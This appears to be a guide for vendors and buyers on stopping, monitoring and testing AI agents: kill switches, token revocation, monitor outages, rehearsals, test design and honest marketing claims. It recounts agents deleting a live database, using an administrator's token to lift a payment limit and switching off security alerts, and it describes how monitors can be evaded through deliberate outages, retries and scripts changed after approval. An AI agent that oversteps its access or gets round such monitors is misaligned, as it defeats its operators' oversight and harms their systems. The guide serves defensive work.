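| Pause the run | The agent's next steps | Calls already sent, subagents, scheduled jobs | Half-finished or urgent work |
| Revoke credentials | New requests to systems that recognise the revocation | The program itself, local commands, any other credentials it holds | The work of anyone sharing the credential |
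| Isolate the machine or network | Traffic to and from that machine | Local programs, subagents elsewhere, jobs on suppliers' systems | Everything else that runs there |
| Undo the changes | Lasting effects of the agent's actions | The agent, unless someone has stopped it | Legitimate changes made since |

An agent can try again after a refusal, which helps an honest agent find another way to do its job but also gives a hijacked agent more attempts. Anthropic's two-stage monitor missed 17% of dangerous actions. If an agent tried five versions of a forbidden action, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 61% of the time. Pausing the run after the second refusal would cut that to 31%. These figures are rough because similar attempts tend to succeed or fail together, but a product should still count refusals and act on them.

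The software around the model pauses a run by holding back the next step. The agent's working text stays intact, so an investigator can read it, and a false alarm only delays the run. Pausing doesn't stop anything the agent has already started. If Maria's invoice agent has scheduled a payment for 17:00, the finance system will still send it. Subagents run in their own loops, so the product needs a list of which agent started which to pause them too. A resumed agent may act on outdated information, for example by paying an invoice that Maria paid by hand during the pause.

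Revoking a credential has a wider effect because it stops every program that uses it. It can still miss accounts that the company's login system does not manage. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reports that Orchid Security, an identity software company, found that two-thirds of non-human accounts sit inside individual applications, where standard identity tools cannot reach them. An administrator who disables the invoice agent in the staff directory may therefore leave it with a working account in the finance system.

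Isolating an employee's laptop from the network cuts off the agent, but also the employee's email. On a server that hosts 40 agents, isolation stops all 40, even if only one misbehaved. The product should keep one connection open to its own control system. Otherwise, the company will lose its records of the machine when it needs them and won't be able to lift the isolation remotely.

Undoing the damage is often the slowest response and sometimes impossible. Restoring Monday's copy of a database brings back what an agent deleted but erases Tuesday's orders, so reversing the agent's changes one at a time from the log is better. A company can't take back a supplier list that has reached an outsider. If the agent copied a password, the company has to replace it. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls a kill switch "an emergency brake, not a rewind button", in a comment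 relayed by Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026).

Companies can make more actions reversible by delaying them. If the finance system collects approved payments and sends them at 17:00, anyone who notices a problem before then can cancel them. Delaying deletions by 48 hours gives the same protection.

### How long revocation takes

Suppose an agent acts every two seconds in a system that accepts revoked tokens until they expire. The agent can take 1,800 more actions if its token expires an hour after the alarm, or 150 if it expires after five minutes. These are the worst cases for tokens with one-hour and five-minute lifetimes, because on average half the lifetime remains when an alarm occurs at a random moment. Both figures assume that the revocation also blocks renewals.

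Shorter-lived tokens add little load to the authorisation server. With five-minute tokens, 500 agents would request 6,000 renewals an hour, or fewer than two a second. But if the server failed for more than five minutes, all 500 agents would stop.

Some systems can check a token with the authorisation server on every request, which makes revocation almost immediate but delays each call. A gateway that holds the token itself can also cut off access at once, but only for calls that pass through it.

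The time before the alarm counts too. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise the alarm, a person takes three more to order a stop, and the token lasts another five, the agent takes 690 actions in those 23 minutes. Cutting the token's remaining life to one minute would prevent 120 of those actions, while cutting detection time to one minute would prevent 420.

### Checking before or after an action

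A check before each action can prevent harm, but it makes the agent wait. A 71-millisecond check adds about 3.6 seconds to a run of 50 tool calls:

50 × 0.071 seconds = 3.55 seconds

Without this check, an agent that acts every two seconds would finish a 50-step run in 100 seconds. The check makes the run about 4% longer. StepShield's AI reviewer took roughly 0.3 to 0.7 seconds per step, which would add 15 to 35 seconds to the same run. *Capsule Security Launches 'AI Circuit Breaker' to Stop Rogue Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid that delay with small, specialised models.

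An average delay can hide long waits. If one check in 100 takes five seconds, about 40% of 50-call runs will include at least one. Vendors should publish the delay that 99% of checks stay under, along with the average.

Checking actions afterwards doesn't slow the agent down and lets the monitor consider several steps together, but the first harmful action always goes through. Most customers need checks both before and after actions. A product can check payments, deletions and outgoing messages before they happen, and review read operations later. *HOL Guard* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source tool that takes this selective approach, pausing risky commands from Claude Code, Cursor and Codex before they run.

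A check beforehand also has to cover exactly what will run. If a monitor approves a command to run a script and the agent changes the script before it runs, the new version runs unchecked. The product should lock the file or check its contents again right when the script runs.

### When the monitor itself fails

Every monitor is sometimes unavailable, and the product must then either allow all actions ("fail open") or block them ("fail closed"). Suppose a monitor works 99.9% of the time and checks a million tool calls a day. In a 30-day month, it will be down for about 43 minutes, during which about 30,000 calls will arrive. A product that fails open lets all of them through unchecked, while one that fails closed makes them wait or fail, even though nearly all are harmless.

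Failing open is riskier than it looks from the number alone, because outages can be deliberate. An attacker who can overload the monitor with requests can choose when the agents go unchecked.

Failing closed can also cause damage. If the monitor fails while an agent is updating a server it has taken offline, the agent may be unable to bring the server back. For jobs like this, the customer should define a safe state in advance and let the agent take the few steps needed to reach it.

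A sensible default during an outage is to let agents keep reading data while the product blocks payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The gateway can keep a local copy of the fixed rules so that some checks still run if the AI reviewer is unavailable. A slow monitor can have the same effect as a broken one, so the vendor should also say how long the product waits for a verdict and what happens when the time runs out.

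### Automatic stops and human approval

A person is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. An automatic stop can be fast enough, but it also acts on false alarms. At 56 false alarms a day, a product that automatically pauses runs is a nuisance because staff have to restart all the harmless ones. If it isolated a machine each time, the company would soon switch it off. Automatic action therefore suits refusals and pauses, which are easy to reverse. A person should usually decide whether to isolate a shared server or restore a database, unless the harm is spreading faster than anyone can respond.

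Requiring a person to approve every risky action may add little protection, because people review frequent requests poorly. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 5% to 14% of dangerous commands. The company's monitor let through 11% of such commands. If the testers also reviewed those, and their errors were unrelated to the monitor's, they would raise the total blocked by only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. A clerk who is accountable for the payments under review may do better than the testers did.

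People who approve an agent's actions are more likely to catch a harmful one if they get fewer requests and better information. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent to run a tool called Auto-Review, which sends only potentially dangerous operations back to the user. For a payment, the approval screen should take the supplier, amount and account number from the finance system, since a hijacked agent could describe the payment falsely. The approval should cover only that exact payment, and the system should refuse any request that nobody answers in time.

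A company can also test whether its reviewers catch false requests. If Maria releases 60 payments a day, her employer could plant one false request a week and record whether she refuses it. After a year, about 50 results would show whether the approval step works. The company should tell staff about the practice and use the results to improve the screen, because a high failure rate usually means reviewers get too many requests or too little information.

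### Who may stop and restart an agent

Stopping an agent should be easier than restarting it. Maria should be able to pause her agent at any time without giving a reason. The agent's owner and the security staff on duty should be able to revoke its credentials. Restarting it should require the owner's agreement and a recorded reason. After a serious incident, a second person from security should also have to approve the restart. Otherwise, the person who most wants the work finished will decide whether it is safe to restart.

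A switch that can stop every agent in the company is a target for attackers. Someone who steals an administrator's account could use it to halt payments or customer service, so a company-wide stop should require two people to trigger it. The switch must also be usable when the normal login system is down.

Some products now let AI agents contain other agents. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes "Guardian Agents" that investigate when another agent's risk score changes. They can recommend containment or apply it themselves, while people control the policy and approval rules. A Guardian Agent has to read evidence that an attacker may have written, so it is also exposed to prompt injection. A customer could let it pause up to 10 agents an hour and require a person's approval beyond that. It should never be able to restart an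 agent that a person has stopped.

### What vendors announced in 2026

Several vendors released containment products between July and November. Their announcements mix functions that customers can use with plans and general assurances.

Microsoft offers the widest range of responses. Riley reports that as an agent's risk score rises, the new controls can limit it to read-only access, hold major actions for human approval, and finally isolate or stop the software running it. Read-only access would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but it protects poorly against theft, because an agent can steal any file it can read if it finds a way to send it. The underlying access policies are better established than the October additions. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* scheduled the policies' general release for July and August. According to Microsoft's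 documentation, they assess an agent's risk before granting access, so a buyer should ask how quickly a new score affects a token the agent already holds.

*Sweet Security launches AI blocking for rogue agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company's product ends unauthorised tool calls and sessions. The company says it can stop them without interrupting legitimate operations, but the announcement gives no error rate or stopping time to support this. Bitdefender's AI Guardian is narrower and easier to check. *Bitdefender launches AI Guardian beta for Mac agents* (Sugue, 2026) reports that it compares each attempted action with a policy, then allows, flags or blocks the action and logs the decision.

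CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch works on the machine where the agent runs. CrowdStrike (2026) says the product will "lay the foundation for coordinated agent containment", which describes a direction for development rather than an available feature.

| Product | Functions announced | Promises and open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's risk-based controls and Guardian Agents | Cut an agent to read-only access, hold actions for approval, isolate or stop it | Controls that explain why an agent acts are still a goal |
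| Sweet Security's Agentic AI Blocking | End tool calls and sessions; stop sensitive data from leaving | How often does it stop legitimate work, and how fast does it act? |
| Orchid Security's identity controls | Change permissions, revoke credentials, suspend workflows, end an agent's authority within an application | Which applications does it cover, and does the agent's program keep running? |
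| Bitdefender's AI Guardian | Allow, flag or block each action by Claude Code or OpenClaw on a Mac | A free test version; other operating systems will follow, with no date |
| CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch | End an agent on a machine, block it from restarting, cut its network access | Coordinated containment across CrowdStrike's other products is still to come |

None of the functions in the table restores a deleted file or recovers a payment. A customer that buys any of these products still needs backups, a delay before payments go out, and someone who knows how to use both.

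### A stopping time that a customer can measure

OpenAI has published a more precise commitment for its own research systems. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk* states that Control Room ends the model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop.

The stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because the servers store each decision about whether a workload may use the model and keep using it until it expires. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. For research on its most advanced models, output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable.

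This commitment is useful to copy because it specifies when timing starts and stops, the maximum time allowed and the systems covered, all of which are missing from a promise to "stop rogue agents instantly".

The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and order the stop. In the September incident, those two steps and the failed shutdown together took hours. Stopping a model's output also does not cancel a command that another system has already accepted.

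An agent that acts every two seconds could take about 17 more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 4,500 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem. If each acted every two seconds, they could take 175,000 actions in the 35 seconds before the stop took effect. A customer with many agents should therefore ask for the stopping time when all of them are running, and for the mild responses to work on the whole group at once.

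### Rehearsing a stop

A stop that nobody has tried may fail when the company needs it, as OpenAI's did in September. The vendor and the customer should rehearse a stop together before the product goes live, then at least every three months and after any major change to the agents or the product. The vendor should supply a harmless test agent and state how long it expects the stop to take. The customer chooses the systems and provides the people who would respond to a real alarm.

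The test agent writes a numbered line to a test folder every two seconds. It does this through the gateway and also directly with its own token. It starts a subagent that does the same, and it schedules one more line for half an hour later. At 10:00:00 the customer orders a stop, then counts the lines that still arrive. The results might look like this:

| Route | Last line | Lines after the order | Reason |
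|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10:00:04 | 2 | Normal delay |
| Direct, with the token | 10:04:50 | 145 | The storage system accepted the token until it expired |
| Subagent | 10:12:00 | 360 | The product had no record of the subagent, and a person had to find it |
| Scheduled job | 10:30:00 | 1 | The stop did not cancel scheduled work |

A vendor that measured only the gateway would report a stopping time of four seconds, but the actual stopping time is half an hour because the agent took its last action then.

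The rehearsal should then cover the parts that depend on people and backups:

1. Trigger an alarm at 3 a.m. without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to order a stop.
2. Switch off the monitor and check that payments and deletions stop while permitted reads continue.
3. Ask someone without the right permission to restart the agent, and confirm that the product refuses.
4. Delete a test database, restore it from a backup, and compare the result with the original.
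5. Restart the agent and check that it does not repeat work that a person finished during the pause.

One successful rehearsal is weak evidence that a stop will work reliably. Even if 20 rehearsed stops in a row succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. The test agent costs almost nothing to run, so the vendor can automate the technical part of the rehearsal and run it every night on a test system. That would give about 90 results between the quarterly rehearsals with staff. If all 90 succeed, the highest plausible failure rate falls to about 3%.

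## Testing the product and letting outsiders test it

Customers can rehearse stopping an agent to find out whether they can end a run once somebody has noticed a problem. To measure how often the product detects misbehaviour, the vendor has to stage misbehaviour many times, mix it with harmless work and count what the product flags. People outside the company should then repeat the test, because developers who know how a monitor works tend to write cases that it catches.

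### Choosing the cases

A test of a product that protects Maria's invoice agent, for example, should use an agent with a mailbox, a supplier list and a payment tool that work like real ones but contain invented companies and account numbers.

Some test cases need an attacker, who could hide instructions in an invoice, change a tool's behaviour after the company has approved it, or plant an instruction in the agent's memory that takes effect a week later.

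Misbehaviour without an attacker is harder to stage, because nobody tells the agent to do anything wrong. The tester has to make an unauthorised action the easiest way to finish the task. For example, the finance system could reject a payment because the invoice is $40 over the purchase order, while a file on the same machine holds an administrator's token that would let the agent raise the limit. An agent that uses the token repeats the PocketOS mistake. Another test could copy one of OpenAI's October incidents by telling the agent not to post in Slack during a task and checking whether it switches off the security alerts.

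Most runs of such a case will be harmless. If the agent uses the token in one run out of 50, the tester needs about 5,000 runs to collect 100 misbehaving ones. Replaying recordings of past misbehaviour requires fewer live runs, but a recording can't show what the agent would do after a refusal. The tester can also replace the model with a script that takes the forbidden step at a set point. Scripts are easy to repeat, though their other steps may look less natural than a real agent's. A sensible plan combines recordings and scripts with a smaller number of live runs.

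The harmless test cases should include some that look risky. For example, a supplier really has changed banks and Maria's manager has approved the new details, or the auditor needs a copy of every payment from last year. A monitor that blocks these will annoy customers even if it handles routine invoices perfectly.

The tester should use the settings that customers receive by default, then repeat the test with any stricter settings the vendor recommends. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 AI agents and found that the same platform can score very differently as shipped and after a customer configures it. The tester should also report the versions of the product, the agent and the model.

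### The AMTSO guidelines

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a security industry body, writes rules for such tests. Its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) first appeared as a draft dated 18 June. Of the 14 listed contributors, six work for companies that sell security products (three of them at Gen Digital), seven work for firms that test such products, and one took part as an individual. None works for a major AI developer.

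AMTSO (2026) announced that its newest working group had developed the draft guidelines "at speed" and invited public comments until 20 July. AMTSO's *Documents* page lists the guidelines as adopted and published on 2 September. A vendor that advertises tests under the guidelines should therefore cite the September version.

The most useful rule in the draft is that a case normally counts only if the harm can happen with the product switched off. Testers should therefore run every case without the product before testing with it, and preferably again afterwards. Otherwise the product may get credit for preventing harm that the model would have avoided anyway.

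Suppose a tester runs an attack 100 times, and the model ignores the hidden instructions in 90 of them. The product stops five of the other 10. A brochure could state that 95% of attacks failed, but the product stopped only half of those that needed stopping. AMTSO tells testers to record refusals by the model separately, as one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | Example with a forged invoice | Credit for the product |
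|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product blocks the change of bank details | Prevention |
| Detected but not prevented | An alert appears, but the details have changed | Detection only |
| Model refusal | The agent ignores the hidden instructions by itself | None |
| Model recognition | The agent remarks that the invoice looks suspicious, then changes the details anyway | None |
| Missed | The details change and no alert appears | None |
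| Inconclusive | The test system crashes halfway through | Undecided |

Under AMTSO's approach, a product can earn credit for stopping an attack at any point before it causes harm. A product that misses hidden instructions but blocks the payment they lead to has still protected the customer. AMTSO also wants products that protect equally well to receive equal scores, whether they are gateways, endpoint programs or part of the agent.

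Because an agent's behavior can vary between runs, testers should repeat runs where that affects the result, and report the spread of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. They should normally reset the agent's memory, files and test accounts between independent runs. They should test harmless tasks as well as attacks, and report false alarms separately so that a high detection score doesn't obscure them. The report should give the number of test cases in each category and where they came from, and no single vendor's cases should dominate.

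The draft leaves two large gaps for a buyer worried about misbehaving agents. It deals almost entirely with attacks and excludes tests of the model's own alignment, so a laboratory could follow it without ever simulating an incident like the PocketOS deletion. It also sets no minimum number of cases or repeats, so a test with 10 attacks and five harmless tasks could comply.

Laboratories had already begun testing AI security products under AMTSO's older, general standard. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a test of gateways and firewalls that started on 4 April, with a publication date of 20 July. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) states that the laboratory designed the test to comply with that standard and is solely responsible for the plan. The test began more than two months before the draft agent guidelines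 appeared, so a vendor should not present the test's results as meeting those guidelines.

### What a perfect score proves

A product that catches every misbehaving run in a test may still miss some in use. If it misses a share *p* of such runs, its chance of missing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible miss rate, at the usual 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For all but very small tests, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer:

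highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a miss

StepShield's main test has 108 misbehaving runs. Even if a product caught all of them, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. The table uses the exact formula.

| Misbehaving runs, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate | Claim the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Catches at least 74% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Catches at least 90% |
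| 108 | 2.7% | Catches at least 97% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Catches at least 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Catches at least 99.9% |

Allowing for a single miss in the test plan greatly increases the number of trials needed to support a claim of 99.9%, to about 4,700.

Repeated runs of one case are not fully independent. If a tester runs 30 cases 10 times each and the product catches all 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate. But if the product always treats the 10 runs of a case alike, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10%. The correct limit is usually between these two, so a report should give both.

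A vendor can also get a perfect score by repeating the test often enough. A product that misses 3% of misbehaving runs has about a 4% chance of catching all of 108 such runs. If the vendor repeats the test 20 times with fresh runs and publishes the best result, the chance of a perfect score rises to just over half. Vendors should say how many times they ran the test. They should also keep some cases hidden from the developers, because a team that fixes each miss and retests on the same cases will reach 100% without necessarily improving on new ones.

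All these limits apply only to misbehaviour like the cases in the test, and an attacker will look for others.

### False alarms on a handful of harmless cases

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, which vendors often measure on far fewer runs. If a product raises no alarm in 20 harmless runs, its false-positive rate could still be about 14%. A company with 1,000 runs a day could get 140 false alarms a day. The vendor needs about 3,000 harmless runs without an alarm to show that the company should expect no more than one a day.

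VectorCertain, which sells a product for blocking agents' unauthorised actions, advertises a false-positive rate of 1 in 160,000. To support that figure as an upper limit, it would need about 480,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. The company says in its release that the product is independently validated, but one of the two MITRE-based test series it cites is a self-evaluation, and together they contain about 25,500 trials.

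Harmless runs are fortunately cheap to collect, because a customer's agents produce them every day. The vendor can replay recorded runs through the monitor and have people check whatever it flags, since a few may turn out to be real misbehaviour. A plan for the invoice agent might look like this:

| Part of the test | Different cases | Runs of each | Highest plausible error rate if the score is perfect, counting cases |
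|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 150 | 5 | 2% |
| Misbehaviour with no attacker | 150 | 5 | 2% |
| Harmless work that looks risky | 300 | 5 | 1% |
| Recorded ordinary work | 3,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Running the first three groups with and without the product takes 6,000 runs. At 10 minutes each, with 50 running at once, they would finish in 20 hours. Most of the work is in writing the 600 cases, which would take one person about 30 weeks at two hours per case, so vendors and laboratories have good reason to share them.

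### What happened to MITRE's evaluations

Security vendors already let outsiders test their endpoint products. Since 2019, MITRE, a US non-profit, has imitated the methods of known hacking groups and recorded how participating products respond. Participation is voluntary, and MITRE does not rank the products.

Participation in MITRE's evaluations of security products fell from 30 vendors in 2022 to 29, then 19, then 11 in 2025, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that all three said they withdrew to put their resources into product development.

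Others suspected that the tests had become too focused on publicity. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025 but not in 2024, called them "vendor theater". A product manager at another vendor pointed out that in 2024 MITRE had started recording the volume of alerts, which made a good result harder to achieve.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, accepted part of the blame. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the evaluations demand a lot of vendors' staff, that MITRE makes them harder every year, and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A forum where vendors helped set each year's objectives had also lapsed, and Clancy said MITRE was working to revive it for a 2026 round. Buyers should look up any score from that round on MITRE's own website, since a vendor can run MITRE's scenarios itself and advertise the results.

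SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that several of the remaining 11 vendors advertised 100% detection or protection in particular categories. After the 2024 round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned against trusting such claims. In her view, a vendor that claims 100% has probably shown only the flattering results, used settings unrealistic for a real company, or treated the exercise as a contest instead of a chance to improve.

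Techzine reports that in MITRE's 2024 test, vendors knew in advance which threat MITRE would imitate and could adjust their products while the test ran. Some turned all kinds of background activity into alerts, which raised their detection scores but would have overwhelmed a real security team.

Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* shows that a product can score 100% on detection and still produce many alerts and false positives. Sophos was one of the vendors with full detection coverage in 2025, but its product generated hundreds of alerts. Products from Sophos, Cybereason and Cynet also blocked harmless activity in the one protection test devoted to false positives. MITRE dropped another test because legitimate administrative work was too hard to tell from an attack. Testers of agent monitors will face that problem constantly, so before the first run they should settle what the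 owner has authorised.

In 2024, two-thirds of participants detected less than half, but the average score in 2025 was close to 100%. Techzine attributes the change partly to weaker participants leaving. But a vendor's absence is poor evidence against its product, since SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, which did not take part, had reported near-perfect results in earlier years. Forrester still supports outside evaluations because buyers otherwise see little of how these products perform.

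For agent products, MITRE's experience argues for fixing the settings before the test and keeping the exact cases secret.

### What a public challenge can show

On 17 November 2026, the Israeli network security company Cato Networks introduced AgentSense, advertising that it "stops harmful agent actions before they execute" (Cato Networks, 2026). The company invited the public to try to defeat the product the same day.

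NEWSru.co.il's *Израильская компания предлагает 30 тысяч долларов тем, кто сумеет обмануть ИИ* (2026) reports that contestants must get a protected agent to do something outside its task by planting instructions in material it reads. The first three to succeed receive $10,000 each. 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026) reports that Cato plans to use the results to improve the product, which is already available to existing licensed customers.

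Offering a prize for a successful attack can uncover weaknesses the developers overlooked, and a successful attack proves that there is at least one way past the protection. An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how many people tried and how hard.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts on agents using 22 AI models. Over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3%. If contestants made only 90 attempts on Cato's agent and all failed, the rule of three would still allow a success rate as high as 3.3%, the same as in that competition. Showing that the rate was 100 times lower would take about 9,000 failed attempts, and the result would apply only to attackers about as skilled as the contestants. The researchers also built a benchmark from the competition data, and attacks in it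 eventually succeeded against nearly every agent.

The size of the prize also limits who takes part, because an attacker with a reliable method might earn more by keeping it secret. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports prizes of $300,000 for attacks on leading companies' models. In August, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 contest, but it is a game for learning about attacks, not a test of CrowdStrike's product.

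A contest's rules can further limit what its results show. Huntr's *Inside Job* (2026), a $15,000 challenge supported by Palo Alto Networks, banned scripts and required contestants to type every attack by hand, restrictions that real attackers don't face.

Even a well-attended contest of this kind would leave out most of the test plan. It offers no prize for showing that AgentSense blocks legitimate work, so entrants could not beat a product that refused every action. It also covers only prompt injection, so it would not test how AgentSense handles an agent that misbehaves on its own.

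Cato could make the contest result far more informative by publishing the number of contestants and attempts, the model and settings, how often the model refused without the product's help, and the false-alarm rate at the same settings. Without those figures, customers can't tell from "nobody has broken it" how well the product works.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reported in June 2026 that 83% of claimed defences lacked independent verification. This figure, which is easy to misread, comes from an assessment of 100 agents by Neelou and colleagues.

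It covers the defences built into AI agents, such as coding assistants and browser agents, not separate products that monitor them. Neelou told Help Net Security that "independent verification" means evidence from public sources, as opposed to vendors' confidential documents, so the term does not imply laboratory testing.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives each agent up to three points for each of five kinds of defence, based on the agent's default configuration. Full marks require published security research or code that anyone can inspect, with compliance certificates as supporting evidence. A control that appears only in the vendor's own documentation can earn two points, and one that the assessors infer from the agent's design can earn one. The project scored existing evidence and did not attack the agents itself.

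A defence in the 83% may therefore work well, and its vendor may even have described it in a public manual. Conversely, published research on a control can count as evidence even if it reveals a weakness. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that outsiders can check only a small part of what agent vendors say about their defences. Adversa AI, which published *AIRQ* (2026), has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI security.

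Neelou and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's defences other than monitoring, so certifying the company can't replace testing the product. They advise buyers to treat a lack of known weaknesses as a sign that nobody has looked closely, because agents that attract more research have more known weaknesses.

### Giving outsiders access

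NSS Labs, a firm that tests security products, has also called for independent and adversarial testing of AI security, in a market where claims are hard to verify, according to SecurityBrief UK. Vendors can make such tests possible by agreeing to a few terms in advance:

- The tester gets the same version and default settings as customers, through an ordinary account.
- The vendor may comment on the method but does not see the cases, and it cannot adjust the product once the test starts.
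- The tester may publish the result, good or bad, with the vendor's reply and a note of who paid.
- The tester reports serious weaknesses privately and gives the vendor a fixed period, such as 90 days, to repair them before publishing the details.
- Both sides keep the raw records until any dispute is over.

The Cloud Security Alliance sets similar conditions for organisations that want to score AI services under its scheme. They must keep the raw results, name the version of the method, disclose when they are scoring their own or an affiliate's products, and get stable scores when they repeat a test.

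Vendors can fairly withhold the wording of a successful attack for a while, because publishing it could help attackers. That risk doesn't justify withholding the miss rate, which customers can act on at once, for example by requiring approval for larger payments.

Customers can also run a small test of their own. Twenty secret cases are too few to confirm that a product catches 99% of misbehaviour, but they can expose an exaggerated claim. A product that caught 99% of such cases would miss two or more of the 20 less than 2% of the time, so a customer that sees two misses has good reason to ask the vendor for its records.

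## Making claims about protection that the evidence supports

Most buyers first learn about a security product from an advertisement, demonstration or sales call, long before they see a test report. Claims tend to get stronger as they move from test reports into marketing and sales. A result such as "flagged 105 of 108 staged runs" can become "98% accurate" in a press release and "stops rogue agents" in a sales call. Vendors need a routine for checking each claim against the evidence before a customer hears it.

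### A procedure for checking claims

One person outside the sales team should keep a register of claims and have the authority to stop publication. The work has five steps:

1. List every claim, including those in product names, slide decks, demonstrations, executives' interviews, answers to customers' questionnaires and material for resellers.
2. Sort the claims into five types: function, performance, coverage, comparison and threat.
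3. Attach evidence to each claim before publication, with the product version, the date and the name of the person who checked it. Reword or delete any claim that has none.
4. State the main limits next to the claim, where a buyer will see them.
5. Set a review date, and bring it forward if the product, its AI model or the agents it watches change.

The table shows one claim of each type for an imaginary monitor that protects invoice agents like Maria's.

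| Type | Claim | Evidence needed | Limit to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | "Blocks changes to suppliers' bank details" | A test that a customer can repeat | Only for calls that pass through the gateway |
| Performance | "Flagged 147 of 150 staged attacks and 3 of 300 harmless runs" | Full records of one test at one setting | The vendor ran the test, with invented invoices |
| Coverage | "Works with Cursor" | Results for each version named | Users with administrator rights can switch it off |
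| Comparison | "Fewer false alarms than product B" | Both products tested on the same cases, each with its maker's recommended settings | Versions and date of the test |
| Threat | "An agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds" | A reliable account of the incident, and a reason why it could happen to this customer | The hosting company later recovered the data |

A short slogan can contain several claims. "Our AI shield instantly stops rogue agents on every platform" contains claims about function ("stops"), performance ("instantly") and coverage ("every platform"). Each needs its own evidence, and few vendors could supply all three.

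Demonstrations also need to show how often the product works. If a product blocks a certain attack 70% of the time, a team that records three attempts has a 97% chance of filming at least one success. The video would be genuine but would mislead anyone who took it as typical. A caption such as "blocked in 14 of 20 attempts" prevents this. In *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026), Fleischaker, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, lists deceptive demonstrations among the faults that the US advertising industry's own review body keeps finding in AI advertising. She also mentions companies that advertise features before releasing them. She advises companies to separate plans from current abilities, because a claim in the present tense needs evidence that exists now.

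Spoken claims are the hardest to control. If a buyer asks whether a gateway would have protected PocketOS, a salesperson who has to improvise will probably say yes, when an accurate answer is "only if it had also covered direct calls to Railway". A vendor can allow its sales staff to reply "we haven't tested that" and give them written answers to the most likely questions.

Reviews take little effort once the tests exist. The test plan for the invoice agent in the previous section takes about 20 hours of machine time, so a vendor could repeat it before each major release. If the new version scores worse, the vendor has to take the old figure off its website the day that version ships, even if the next scheduled review is months away.

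### What US law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US law against deceptive business practices. Under that law, a seller must already have adequate evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, when it makes a performance claim. A seller without this evidence can break the law even if nobody has proved the claim false.

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), testing showed that the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-written text. The FTC alleged that the model's developers had trained or fine-tuned it only for academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. Even a score of 98% on student essays would therefore not have supported the claim.

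Under the FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. Within a day of making such a claim, it must describe the evidence on the product's web page. Any vendor could adopt that last rule voluntarily. According to the FTC, breaking a final order can cost up to $53,088 per violation.

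Evolv Technologies sells AI-based scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the FTC described the result as "a 50% false alarm rate". This could mean that half of the alarms were false or that half of the people screened set off a false alarm. Publishing the underlying counts would avoid this ambiguity.

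Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), describes the evidence Evolv now needs. Qualified people must have run and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. Evolv must also weigh the results against all other relevant evidence, including less favorable tests.

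The order covers claims about false alarms, comparisons with metal detectors, labour costs and test results. It also covers implied claims, including those implied by a product's name. It binds only Evolv, but a vendor that names its product a "kill switch" should expect buyers to believe the product stops the whole agent, including any subagents and scheduled jobs.

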